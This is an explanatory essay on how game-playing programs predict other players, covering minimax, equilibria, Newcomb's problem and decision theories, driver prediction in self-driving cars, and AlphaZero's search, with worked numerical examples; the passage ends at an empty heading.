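# Learned opponent and partner models in game-tree search

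## Game trees, search and Newcomb's problem

Game-tree search is the usual way for a computer program to choose a move in a game such as chess. The program works through possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to, and picks the move with the best prospects. Claude Shannon described this method in a 1949 paper, and Alan Turing and David Champernowne designed a chess program around it at about the same time. According to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020), the computer Turing tried in 1952 could not run the program, so he carried out its instructions himself at a chessboard, taking about half an hour a move.

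A program that chooses a move by looking ahead (a searcher) controls only its own moves, so it has to predict everyone else's. Over the past decade, these predictions have increasingly come from neural networks trained on large numbers of games. A prediction of how another player will act is called an opponent model if that player is a rival and a partner model if they are a teammate. DeepMind's AlphaZero (chess, shogi and Go), the poker programs DeepStack and Libratus, the Stratego program Ataraxos, several agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi and Meta's Diplomacy player Cicero all look ahead with some trained or computed model of the other players. They rely on different assumptions about those players, above all about whether the others would act differently if the program played differently. Their designers mostly discuss this in the language of game theory. Philosophers have disagreed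 in print since 1969 about a similar question raised by Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

### A game of two moves

In a two-move game, the searcher goes left or right, and the opponent sees this move and answers up or down. The opponent then gives the searcher the number of points shown here.

| | Opponent answers up | Opponent answers down |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher goes left | 6 | 1 |
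| Searcher goes right | 2 | 3 |

The game tree is a diagram of every way this game can go. *Minibal* (2026) describes its nodes as positions and its edges as moves. The nodes at the bottom carry the final results, which in chess or Go are normally +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The tree here has one node at the top, two below it and four at the bottom. The searcher looks ahead by working backwards from the results. After left, the searcher gets 6 if the opponent goes up and 1 if the opponent goes down, so a competent opponent goes down. After right, the opponent's better move is up, which gives the searcher 2. Left is therefore worth 1 and right is worth 2, so the searcher goes right. This procedure is called minimax because it alternates between the searcher's best option and the opponent's.

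Real games are too big to search to the end. If each position offers *w* moves and the search goes *d* moves deep, the tree has about *w^d* end points. Chess offers around 35 moves in a typical position, so two moves by each side make some 1.5 million lines of play. Plaat puts the number of possible positions at about 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go. Programs therefore stop searching at some depth and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Older chess programs used a formula written by experts, a weighted sum of features such as material, mobility and the safety of the king. Newer ones often use a network that has learned to predict the result. The estimate is quick but rough. A hand-written formula can't detect, for instance, that the queen is about to be captured on the next move, so the program relies on search to find such threats.

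The value of a position in an unfinished game depends on how the players continue from it. If a network learns its values from finished games, those values reflect how those games were played. A search can therefore include assumptions about the opponent both in the replies it examines within the tree and in the values it uses where the tree stops.

### When the opponent cannot see the move

The game changes if the searcher writes its move on a slip of paper and the opponent has to answer up or down before reading it. The payoffs stay the same, but the opponent can no longer tell the position after left from the position after right. Those two positions form an information set, which is a set of situations that a player cannot tell apart given what it has seen. Kubíček and Lisý (2025) give a poker example in *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games*. A player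 who holds two kings knows only its own hand and the betting so far. Before any shared cards are on the table, its information set contains 1,225 situations, one for each hand the opponent might have.

A policy (game theorists more often say "strategy") is a rule that gives the probability of each action at every information set a player could face, including those that never come up in play. A best response is a policy that scores highest against the other players' given policies. In the slip-of-paper game, if the searcher always goes right, the opponent's best response is always up, and the searcher gets 2. If the searcher always goes left, the opponent's best response is down, and the searcher gets 1.

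The searcher can do better than either by mixing. Suppose it goes left one time in six. Against up it then averages 6 × 1/6 + 2 × 5/6, or about 2.67. Against down it averages 1 × 1/6 + 3 × 5/6, which is the same, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one over the other. If the opponent goes up one time in three, left and right also both earn the searcher 2.67. These two policies form a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. The equilibrium value of the game to the searcher is 2.67.

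A policy's exploitability is how much it loses, relative to the equilibrium value, against an opponent who knows the policy and plays the best response to it. "Always right" has an exploitability of 0.67 and "always left" has 1.67. Kubíček and Lisý point out that in games of this type exploitability is never negative, and is zero exactly when the policy belongs to an equilibrium.

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess or heads-up poker, whatever one side wins the other loses. In a general-sum game the payoffs need not cancel, so both players can gain together or lose together. Diplomacy, with its shifting alliances, is general-sum, and Hanabi is the extreme case in which all the players share one score. The idea of an equilibrium still applies in general-sum games, but exploitability is harder to carry over, because a game can have several equilibria that give a player different payoffs.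 Researchers therefore often measure something slightly different. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, defines exploitability for any number of players as the average amount each could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their policies. This average describes the whole set of policies and gives no guarantee to any one player.

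### Where the prediction comes from

In the version where the opponent sees the move, minimax sent the searcher right, for 2 points, because a competent opponent answers left with down. But if the opponent is a person who sometimes errs and answers up with probability *q*, left is worth 6*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 5*q*, which beats a safe 2 when *q* is above one fifth. With a network that estimates *q* at one half, the searcher values left at 3.5 and goes left. If the network is wrong and the opponent never errs, the searcher gets 1 point instead of the 2 it would have got by going right.

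More search would not help here because the tree is already complete. It lists what the opponent can do, but the searcher still needs a separate assumption about what the opponent will do.

The most cautious assumption is that every reply will be the one that hurts the searcher most. In a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, this is safe, at least when the search reaches the end of the game. The searcher gets its 2 points against any opponent but gives up the chance of 6. Outside zero-sum games, the assumption quickly becomes unreasonable. In Hanabi, a cooperative game, a searcher that expected its teammates to work against it would hardly be able to play.

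A searcher can also treat the opponent as a copy of itself. Plaat remarks that minimax is already a kind of self-play, because the imagined opponent uses the same algorithm and is just as smart. In the two-move game, assuming a copy gives the same answer as assuming the worst case, but the two can differ when the search has to stop early. If the searcher's value estimate for some position is wrong, its imagined opponent uses the same wrong estimate, and a real opponent with a better one can do more damage than the computed "worst case". AlphaZero makes the copy explicit by using one network to supply likely moves and values for both sides inside Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising continuations instead of trying them all.

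When the other players are people, a network trained on records of human games may predict them better than a copy of the program would. Cicero starts from such a model. The model can anticipate mistakes and conventions that no calculation from the rules would reveal, but its accuracy depends on how closely the current players resemble those in the records.

Poker programs have mostly calculated an equilibrium instead of starting with a prediction of the opponent. The searcher works out policies for every player at once and adjusts them until each is close to a best response to the others, so the same calculation produces both the opponent's predicted play and the searcher's own. Kubíček and Lisý describe this as the general pattern for sound search in games with hidden information.

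### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You stand in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already guessed which you will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed you would take that box alone. Nothing you do now can change the contents.

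| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, you should choose the act with the best effects. Your choice has no effect on the opaque box, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column of the table, so you should take both. Defenders of the theory grant that people who take one box end up richer, but reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* also concedes that it may well be rational to cultivate beforehand a disposition to take one box, even though taking one box is irrational when the time comes.

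Evidential decision theory recommends the act you would be gladdest to learn you had taken. If the predictor is right with probability *R*, then under this theory taking one box is worth *R* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000. Neal (2026) calculates in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that at 90% accuracy these values are $900,000 and $101,000, and that taking one box is worth more whenever *R* is above 0.5005. The two theories therefore conflict even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip.

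Functional and updateless decision theory choose the procedure or policy behind an act rather than the act itself, and both recommend taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. In *Functional Decision Theory*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), the agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, given that the predictor's model of the agent is in effect a second run of the same procedure. The updateless version began with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which counts the consequences of an algorithm's output in every program that calls it or computes an equivalent. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* page describes the best agent as the one with the best mapping from observations to actions, as judged by its beliefs before it observed anything.

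Neal says fifty-seven years of argument have produced no consensus, and his answer depends on how the predictor works. If it relies on statistical patterns among people like him, he would take both boxes. If it simulates his thoughts in detail, he would take only one, because he could not tell whether he was the person or the simulation, and the simulation's choice determines what goes in the box.

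In a variant closer to game programs, two identical programs play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each must cooperate or defect without seeing the other's move. In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein give each program 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and its victim 0. A program that reasons causally assigns some probability *p* that the other will cooperate, holds it constant, and finds that cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting 2*p* + 1. Both programs therefore defect and get 1 each. Soares and Fallenstein object to holding *p* constant, since identical programs cannot do different things. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an agent that picks the best policy but counts only ordinary physical causes.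 This agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem but still defects against its twin. To cooperate, it must also treat the twin's policy as following from its own.

Decisions are Newcomb-like when other players' behavior depends on the agent's policy by some route other than seeing what the agent does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, remarked that such problems were familiar in decision theory but had been largely absent from research on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many game programs. An ordinary game tree represents only the dependence that comes from observation, with branches for what happens after the opponent sees the searcher go left. In the two-move game, the searcher went left because its network put the chance of a mistaken answer at one half. Suppose that the opponent has studied the searcher's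 earlier games, or owns a copy of it, and has prepared the right answer because it knows that the searcher goes left. The searcher then gets 1, although it correctly calculated an expected payoff of 3.5 from its network's estimate.

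## What it means to hold another player's predicted behavior fixed

The searcher that expected 3.5 points and got 1 may have had a good network, since opponents in general may respond to left with up half the time. This opponent didn't, because it had prepared for a player who goes left. The searcher relied on a fixed prediction, which does not change as the searcher compares its own possible policies. The searcher recomputes a responsive prediction for each policy it considers, so it evaluates "always go left" against an opponent who is prepared for left.

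A fixed prediction can fail for two reasons. The predicted probability may be wrong, for example because opponents answer up one time in ten rather than one time in two, and more recorded games will correct it. Or no single probability may be right, because the opponent's behavior depends on the searcher's policy. More games against the searcher's current policy won't fix this, since they include no opponents who prepared for a different one.

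### Three rules for choosing

The searcher's move is *a*, the opponent's move is *b*, the searcher gets *u*(*a*, *b*) points, and *m* is the predicted probability. A policy π gives each move *a* the probability π(*a*).

| Rule | The searcher picks | Score to maximize |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | a move *a* | sum over *b* of *m*(*b*) × *u*(*a*, *b*) |
| Action-conditional | a move *a* | sum over *b* of *m*(*b* given *a*) × *u*(*a*, *b*) |
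| Policy-conditional | a policy π | sum over *a* and *b* of π(*a*) × *m*(*b* given π) × *u*(*a*, *b*) |

In the two-move game, these rules can recommend different moves. If the opponent goes up half the time whatever the searcher does, left is worth 3.5 and right 2.5, so the unconditional rule selects left. If the opponent instead answers left with down and right with up, the action-conditional rule selects right, as minimax did.

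Now suppose the opponent knows the searcher's policy but can't see which move it chose. The policy-conditional rule then picks the equilibrium policy, which goes left one time in six and earns 2.67 on average. It is the only one of the three rules under which mixing can score higher than every single move. The other two rules score each move separately, so a mixture's score is an average of the moves' scores and can't exceed the highest of them.

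### When the opponent sees the move

The action-conditional rule covers two different situations. In one, such as chess, *m*(*b* given *a*) predicts the reply of an opponent who sees the searcher's move. The opponent can have a single policy, such as "answer left with down and right with up", which the searcher holds fixed while comparing its own moves. The prediction is still fixed in this case because the predicted policy stays the same, even though the predicted reply depends on the searcher's move.

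*Where Planning Changes the Outcome of Orbital Games* (Eddy, Al-Husseini and Kochenderfer, 2026) simulates encounters in which one spacecraft tries to come within 10 meters of another. One of the pursuers uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose among nine thruster commands, including doing nothing. It isn't given the evader's policy, so at every step down the tree it draws one of two preset policies, coasting or fleeing at full thrust, with equal probability. The fleeing policy reacts to the pursuer's position by thrusting away from it. But the two policies and their probabilities stay fixed whatever policy the pursuer adopts, and even if the real evader has been fleeing for ten minutes.

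Averaged over 25 combinations of thrust and fuel, this pursuer caught every coasting evader, 45% of the fleeing ones, and only 31% of those that planned ahead assuming it would come straight at them. Another pursuer, which planned by predicting that the evader would flee, caught 62% of that last group. It also searched differently, so its prediction may not explain the whole gap. Eddy and colleagues found elsewhere that how well an evader did depended more on which pursuer it predicted than on how many continuations it sampled.

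All of these are mistakes about what the opponent is like. Every pursuer faced the same evaders, and no evader's policy depended on which pursuer it would meet, so it was right to hold the predicted behavior fixed even where the prediction was wrong.

### When the move is only evidence

In the other situation, the players move at the same time. The opponent can't reply to *a*, but *a* may still help predict *b*. For instance, Cicero weights its predictions of the other players' simultaneous moves by the move it is considering.

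Suppose a website has recorded thousands of slip-of-paper games between players who each learned from one of two coaches. Coach A teaches first players to go left and second players to answer up. Coach B teaches first players to go right and second players to answer down. The two players in a game always have the same coach, and a quarter of the pairs have coach A. In the records, the second player always answers left with up, and the first player scores 6. The second player always answers right with down, and the first player scores 3. A searcher that conditions its prediction of the reply on its own move therefore goes left.

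But the searcher had neither coach. If it joins the site and plays a random opponent, that opponent goes up a quarter of the time, whatever the searcher writes on its slip. Left is worth 2.25 and right is worth 2.75, so the searcher should go right. The players' moves are correlated in the records because the players shared a coach, not because one player's move affected the other's.

Conditioning, written *P*(*b* | *a*), gives how often *b* occurs in the cases where *a* occurred. Intervening, written *P*(*b* | do(*a*)), gives how often *b* would occur if someone set *a* from outside. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) gives a condition under which the two agree: the prediction must take in the whole state along with the agent's action, and no hidden factor may influence both that action and what follows. The coach is such a hidden factor, so the condition fails here. If the records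 named the coaches, a searcher could look at coach A's pupils separately, and within that group the first player's move would carry no further information.

The two kinds of prediction also need different data. MacDermott and colleagues explain that an agent can learn what an action is evidence for by watching similar agents in the same situation. To learn what an action causes, an experimenter has to assign actions at random, in a way that no predictor could have foreseen. Learning the effects of a policy requires the same experiment with whole decision rules in place of single actions. Functional decision theory requires knowing what would happen if every copy of a program behaved differently at once, and MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how an agent would learn this, even in principle.

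### A tested case: predicting other drivers

Self-driving car engineers have run into this problem. Before merging, a car has to estimate what the driver behind will do if it pulls out, and this estimate usually comes from recordings of ordinary traffic.

Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, trained a network on recordings equivalent to 18 years of continuous driving. In 95% of the training examples, the network received one car's actual future path and predicted the paths of the cars around it. This extra input cut the prediction error by about 10%. They also used the network to score how strongly two cars interact, but the score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't distinguish a car that forced its neighbor to brake from one that moved because its neighbor was already braking.

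Planning a merge into traffic requires distinguishing a path that a driver took for reasons connected to the traffic from a path that a planner proposes to take regardless. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), motion prediction models that take a car's path as input are trained on paths that cars actually took. Planners then give them candidate paths and compare the results.

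*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) shows how conditioning a prediction of human behavior on a robot's plan can mislead. In a simulation, two cars start 15 meters from the point where their paths cross. The human's car is traveling at 8 meters per second and the robot's at 5, so the human would normally go first. The robot plans to accelerate hard to 10. When the prediction was conditioned on the robot following that plan, the human always gave way and the cars never collided. When the robot was made to carry out the plan whatever the human did, the human sometimes failed to give way, and otherwise began braking much later than the conditional prediction implied. In ordinary traffic, a slower car tends to speed up because the other one is yielding, so its acceleration is evidence of yielding, and the conditional prediction in effect describes a human who knew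 the robot's plan in advance.

They then looked for the same flaw in Trajectron++, a well-known prediction model, using real driving data. They split the robot car's six-second future into three parts and measured how much each part contributed to predicting the other cars' first two seconds. The last two parts should contribute nothing, because drivers can't react to what hasn't happened yet, but on average each contributed about a third as much as the first. Blocking one faulty input channel reduced those contributions to roughly zero. It also reduced the model's advantage over a model with no information about the robot's future from 13.4% to 4.8% on one standard accuracy measure, so a benchmark based on recordings alone would favor the flawed version.

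Some planners are designed to prevent the leak. *Tree-structured Policy Planning with Learned Behavior Models* (2023) requires "causal consistency", meaning that the car's actions after a given stage must not affect the predictions up to that stage.

That requirement doesn't guarantee good predictions. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compares five planners in simulated traffic, with 20 runs each. On a motorway on-ramp, the planner whose predictions ignored its own plans was the slowest and still collided in 10% of runs (two collisions). Three planners used simplified predictions of how others would react. One, for example, considered only each driver's most likely response. These three collided in 15% to 25% of runs because their predictions overestimated how much other drivers would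 cooperate. The full method had no collisions. It shares its prediction model with the three simplified versions, and at each step that model uses only the earlier part of the car's plan, so the leak in Trajectron++ can't explain their collisions. Twenty runs is a small sample, but the results suggest that letting predictions react to the searcher can lead to more collisions if the predicted reactions are too cooperative.

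### How others can depend on a policy without seeing the move

Drivers respond to what they see. Other players' behavior can also depend, in several ways, on the searcher's policy before the searcher has made a move.

The most direct way for an opponent to learn what a program will do is to run a copy of it. Game theorists have studied an extreme version called program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that reads the other's source code before acting. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, describe one such program, FairBot, which cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other. A neural network's policy is encoded in millions of numbers that another network can't usefully read, so Lin and colleagues write policies as code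 and have a language model revise one player's code while the other's stays fixed. But a fixed program that reads its opponent's code may still behave differently when that code changes.

More commonly, a player learns another's policy from experience. A poker player who has played a thousand hands against a program can estimate how often it bluffs. Lin and colleagues point out two difficulties with learning an opponent's policy this way. The policy may change while the player is gathering evidence, and the opponent may also be modeling the player, so that each has to guess what the other guesses. Players can also learn from messages. In Diplomacy, players negotiate before they write their orders, and a promise of support may let an ally infer what the sender intends to do.

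The players may also share code or training. If two programs were trained on the same games, each one's policy is informative about the other's, even though neither has studied the other. For identical programs, MacDermott and colleagues show that whether the other copy's behavior stays fixed depends on what it means to change a policy. The other copy behaves as before if the change affects only the policy that one copy's code produces when it runs, but it changes too if the change affects the policy that the code produces everywhere.

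Timing also matters for the other routes. An opponent who studied last month's games prepared for last month's policy, and the searcher can't change that preparation by switching policies today. But if the designers choose a policy before anyone studies it, their choice does affect how opponents prepare. Philosophers disagree about whether a planner should count this kind of dependence when it later chooses a move.

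The searcher's best policy also depends on how much the opponent can predict. An opponent with a copy of the program can compute that it goes left one time in six, and one who also has the seed of its random number generator can compute which way it will go this time. In the slip-of-paper game, mixing earns 2.67 against the first opponent. The second can choose the best reply to each move, so the same policy earns 1 when it goes left and 2 when it goes right, or 1.83 on average. Always going right earns 2, so the searcher should stop mixing against that opponent.

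### Newcomb's problem as a game tree

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor moves first and either puts $1 million in the opaque box or leaves it empty. You move second, without seeing what it did, so your two decision points form a single information set. The game tree has four end points.

| Predictor's move | You take one box | You take both |
|---|---|---|
| Fills the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
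| Leaves it empty | $0 | $1,000 |

To search this tree, a program needs the probability *f* that the box is full. With the prediction held fixed, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *f* on average, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × *f* + $1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *f* is, so a more accurate estimate of *f* would not change the program's choice.

With a responsive prediction there are two probabilities, *f*₁ for people whose policy is to take one box and *f*₂ for people whose policy is to take both. Taking one box pays more on average when

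$1,000,000 × *f*₁ > $1,000,000 × *f*₂ + $1,000,

which means that *f*₁ − *f*₂ has to be greater than 0.001. If the predictor is right with probability *R* about both kinds of people, then *f*₁ = *R* and *f*₂ = 1 − *R*. The condition becomes 2*R* − 1 > 0.001, so *R* has to be above 0.5005, or 50.05%, which is Neal's figure.

The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the smaller prize. With $500,000 in the transparent box, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. Accuracy matters only through its effect on the difference between *f*₁ and *f*₂. A predictor that always fills the opaque box is right about everyone who takes one box, but *f*₁ and *f*₂ are equal, so taking both pays more.

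Conditioning on the act and choosing a whole policy both lead the player to take one box here, but they lead to different choices if the opaque box is replaced with a transparent one. In the version MacDermott and colleagues use, the predictor is right 99% of the time and fills the box if it expects the player to take only that box on seeing it full. Once the player can see the million dollars, their choice is no longer evidence about whether it's there, so a player who conditions on the act takes both boxes. Such players find the box full only 1% of the time and average $11,000. A player whose policy is to take only that box when it's full, and both when it's empty, averages $990,010.

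MacDermott and colleagues tie the prediction to the player's decision rule rather than to the act, because otherwise a contrary player could make every prediction false by taking one box only when it was empty. An ordinary search cannot represent this dependence, because it uses the same probability at the predictor's node for every policy it compares. Standard reinforcement learning has the same limitation, since it treats the environment as independent of the learner's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a result of Bell and colleagues that agents that learn a value for each action may never settle on the best policy when rewards depend directly on the policy.

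## AlphaZero and games where nothing is hidden

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board and take turns. An opponent who has studied a program's games, or even owns a copy of it, still has to respond to each move it plays. AlphaZero relies on this and learns nothing about its particular opponent. It predicts the opponent's moves with the same neural network and search that it uses to choose its own.

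### How the search works

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, called the move's prior. It also outputs a value from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win), which estimates how the game will end for the player whose turn it is.

The *Alphazero Primer* from Lc0, an open-source chess program based on AlphaZero, describes the search as a loop of three steps. The program follows moves down the tree from the current position until it reaches a position it hasn't evaluated. The network then supplies a value for that position and priors for the moves there. Finally, the program carries the value back up the path, updating each move's visit count and average value. Each pass is called a simulation. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has visited most often.

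On the way down, the program follows the move *a* with the highest score:

*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *n*(*a*))

*Q*(*a*) is the move's average value, *P*(*a*) is the prior probability the network gives it, and *n*(*a*) is how many times the search has tried it. *N* is the number of visits to the position, and *c* is a constant that sets how much the program explores. The first term favors moves that have turned out well, and the second favors moves with a high prior that the search has seldom tried. UFAL's *NPFL122, Lecture 10* (2021), a Charles University lecture, gives AlphaZero's *c* as 1.25 at first and slightly more as visits accumulate, and remarks that the published paper contains no experiments to support these numbers.

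One player's gain is the other's loss, so a position worth 0.6 to one player is worth −0.6 to the other. The program therefore multiplies the value by −1 after each turn as it passes the value back up the tree, as described in *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020). This sign change is the only information in the search about what the opponent wants.

### Four simulations

The two-move game fits AlphaZero's scale if its points run from −1 to +1 instead of from 1 to 6. The searcher's results are then:

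| | Opponent answers up | Opponent answers down |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher goes left | +1 | −1 |
| Searcher goes right | −0.6 | −0.2 |

Right is still the minimax move, but suppose the network models the opponent poorly. It gives left a prior of 0.7 and right a prior of 0.3. After left, it gives the opponent's blunder, up, a prior of 0.8 and values the position at −0.6 for the opponent. After right, it gives the opponent's two answers equal priors and values the position at +0.4 for the opponent. Untried moves start with an average value of 0, *c* is 1.25, and the network's first evaluation of a position counts as a visit.

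| Simulation | Score of left | Score of right | Path followed | Result for the searcher | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.38 | left | +0.6 | left: 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.53 | left, up | +1 | left: 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.65 | left, down | −1 | left: 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.75 | right | −0.4 | right: −0.4 |

In the second simulation, the program follows the network's prediction and the opponent blunders by playing up. In the third, it reaches the same position, but up now has an average value of −1 for the opponent. Even with the exploration term, up scores −0.29 against 0.35 for down, so the search tries down and finds the refutation to left. By the fourth simulation, left looks bad enough for the program to try right. If the search continues, right overtakes left at the twenty-fifth simulation, with 13 visits to 12.

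### Where the predictions come from

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe how AlphaZero learned its priors and values. The network started with random weights, and the program played against itself, running 800 simulations for each move of either side. For each position it stored the share of visits that each move received, π(*a*), and the final result, *z*. Training then adjusted the network's value *v* and priors *p*(*a*) to reduce

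(*z* − *v*)² − sum over *a* of π(*a*) × log *p*(*a*)

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term is smallest when the value matches the result. The second is smallest when the priors match the visit shares, so the network learns to guess at once what the search took 800 simulations to work out. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better examples to learn from. In chess, this took nine hours and 44 million games on thousands of specialized processors.

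The prior at an opponent's turn predicts what AlphaZero's own search would do there. The value estimates how the game would end if AlphaZero played both sides. These predictions improve in training, but the network stays the same during a game, whoever the opponent is.

A program can predict human players less accurately than another and still play much better, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) showed in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. They compared AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's self-taught predecessor, with a program whose network had the same design but was trained on expert human games. The human-trained network was better at predicting both the moves and the results of professional players, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent model, because each network also suggested its program's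 own moves.

AlphaZero's predictions, learned only from playing against itself, also worked against a very different opponent. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program that examined about a thousand times as many positions per second. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

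### Why the opponent's preparation doesn't matter

If a search could follow every line of play to the end, it could work backwards from the results, as in the two-move game. Game theorists call this backward induction. Every position would then have a single minimax value, and the searcher would have a move that guarantees at least that value.

The guarantee holds against every opponent, including one that has read the program's code. The opponent's policy may depend on the searcher's, but the tree already includes every reply the opponent could make, and the search has allowed for the one that is worst for the searcher. In the two-move game, going right earns at least 2 points whether or not the opponent predicted it. The searcher also doesn't need to randomize its moves, so an opponent gains nothing by knowing the seed of its random number generator. If the opponent doesn't play its best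 reply, the searcher's score is the same or better.

AlphaZero only approximates this calculation, because it averages the results below a move and some of those results come from poor replies. If a move's prior is above zero, its exploration term keeps growing between visits, so the program eventually tries it again. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, by Coquelin and Munos (2007), makes the same point about UCT, an older selection rule without priors. The better replies gradually take up nearly all the visits, and the average approaches the minimax value. In the worked example, the first two results for left were too high by 1.6 and 2. Together they raise its average by 0.3 after 12 visits, but would raise it by only 0.003 after 1,200.

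The averaging may even help. Silver and colleagues argue in the 2017 preprint that a network's errors tend to cancel out over a large part of the tree, whereas exact minimax passes the largest errors up to the root. But according to *Minibal*, a program named Athénan has outperformed AlphaZero in many games using a form of minimax and no learned move probabilities. In games like these, such probabilities help a program decide which moves to search first, but a strong program can do without them.

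### When the search is too short

A guarantee that holds with unlimited search may be of little use within a real time limit. Suppose the network gives a prior of 0.1% to a winning reply for the opponent, and the reply that the search currently prefers is worth 0.5 to the opponent. The winning reply starts with an average of 0, so the program won't try it until *c* × 0.001 × √*N* exceeds 0.5. Even with *c* slowly increasing, this takes more than 40,000 visits to that position. In training, AlphaZero ran only 800 simulations to choose each move. It also added random noise to the priors so that it would try unlikely moves, but only at the current position, not deeper in the tree.

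AlphaZero's search can fail even without a bad prior. Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, analyze a one-player game designed to mislead it. In the 20-step version, the player can stop at once for a reward of 0.95, stop after one step for 0.90, and so on down to 0, but continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. Each further step looks worse than stopping, until the last one. If both moves always have equal priors, AlphaZero's selection rule can need at least 2^2048 simulations to find the reward of 1, while a program that listed every sequence of moves would have about a million to check.

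Ordinary games aren't built this way. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that worst-case results of this kind don't explain why UCT does well in Go with a limited number of simulations. Search helps a great deal in practice. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most likely move without looking ahead, and 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. On that scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about three games in four.

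Still, a program with limited search can lose to an opponent that knows where its network is wrong, so preparing for a specific opponent matters again. Later attacks on Go programs exploited such errors.

### A third player

Adding a third player removes the guarantee even with unlimited search. For example, player 1 might have to choose between a three-way draw and a gamble. If player 1 gambles, player 2 can no longer win but decides whether player 1 or player 3 wins.

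| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes the draw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 gambles, player 2 helps player 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Player 1 gambles, player 2 helps player 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Player 2 scores −1 either way, so calculating its best reply doesn't determine what it will do. In a two-player zero-sum game, such ties are harmless, because replies that are equally good for the opponent are equally good for the searcher. Here, player 2's choice between tied replies determines whether player 1 wins or loses. Player 2 might even choose whom to help based on how player 1 has treated it in earlier games, so that its reply depends on player 1's policy as well as on the move it sees.

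Petosa and Balch (2019), in *Multiplayer AlphaZero*, adapted the algorithm to games with more than two players. Their network predicts a separate value for each player, and at each turn the search uses the value for the player to move instead of reversing the sign of a single value. This amounts to max^n, which assumes that each player tries to maximize its own score. Because the network learns from self-play, its predictions also depend on how the copies tend to choose when they are indifferent. If copies in player 2's place help player 1 seven times in ten, the network will value gambling at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The program will then gamble, and will lose every time if player 2 always helps player 3.

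A searcher could recover a guarantee by assuming that the other two players will join forces against it. In this example, it would take the draw. But the assumption is often too pessimistic, since they are also competing with each other.

Petosa and Balch tested their version on two small three-player games: tic-tac-toe on a three-by-five board, and Connect 4 with three in a row to win. Four graduate students played 24 games of each, always one student against two copies of the program. The students won none of the tic-tac-toe games and drew 10, and they won 5 of the Connect 4 games. Petosa and Balch attribute the program's five losses to a network that hadn't fully learned the game. In the games against students, each copy's assumption about its rivals was correct for one of the two. A single copy also did well against two players that used ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, but Petosa and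 Balch didn't test the program against rivals that had agreed to cooperate.

### Payoffs that are not opposed

The guarantee also requires the two players to be competing for the same points. Suppose that both players in the two-move game receive the searcher's score. A search that reverses the sign of that score for the other player predicts that left will be answered with down, for 1 point, so the searcher goes right. The other player, maximizing its own score, answers down, and each gets 3. If the searcher had gone left, the other player would have answered up and each would have got 6.

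Giving each player a separate value, as in the multiplayer version, corrects this mistake. The searcher now goes left and expects 6. But if its partner slips and answers down, the searcher gets 1, less than the 2 it was sure of by going right. The searcher therefore has to predict its partner's play correctly, whereas with opposed payoffs a surprising reply can't leave it worse off than it expected.

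### Simultaneous moves

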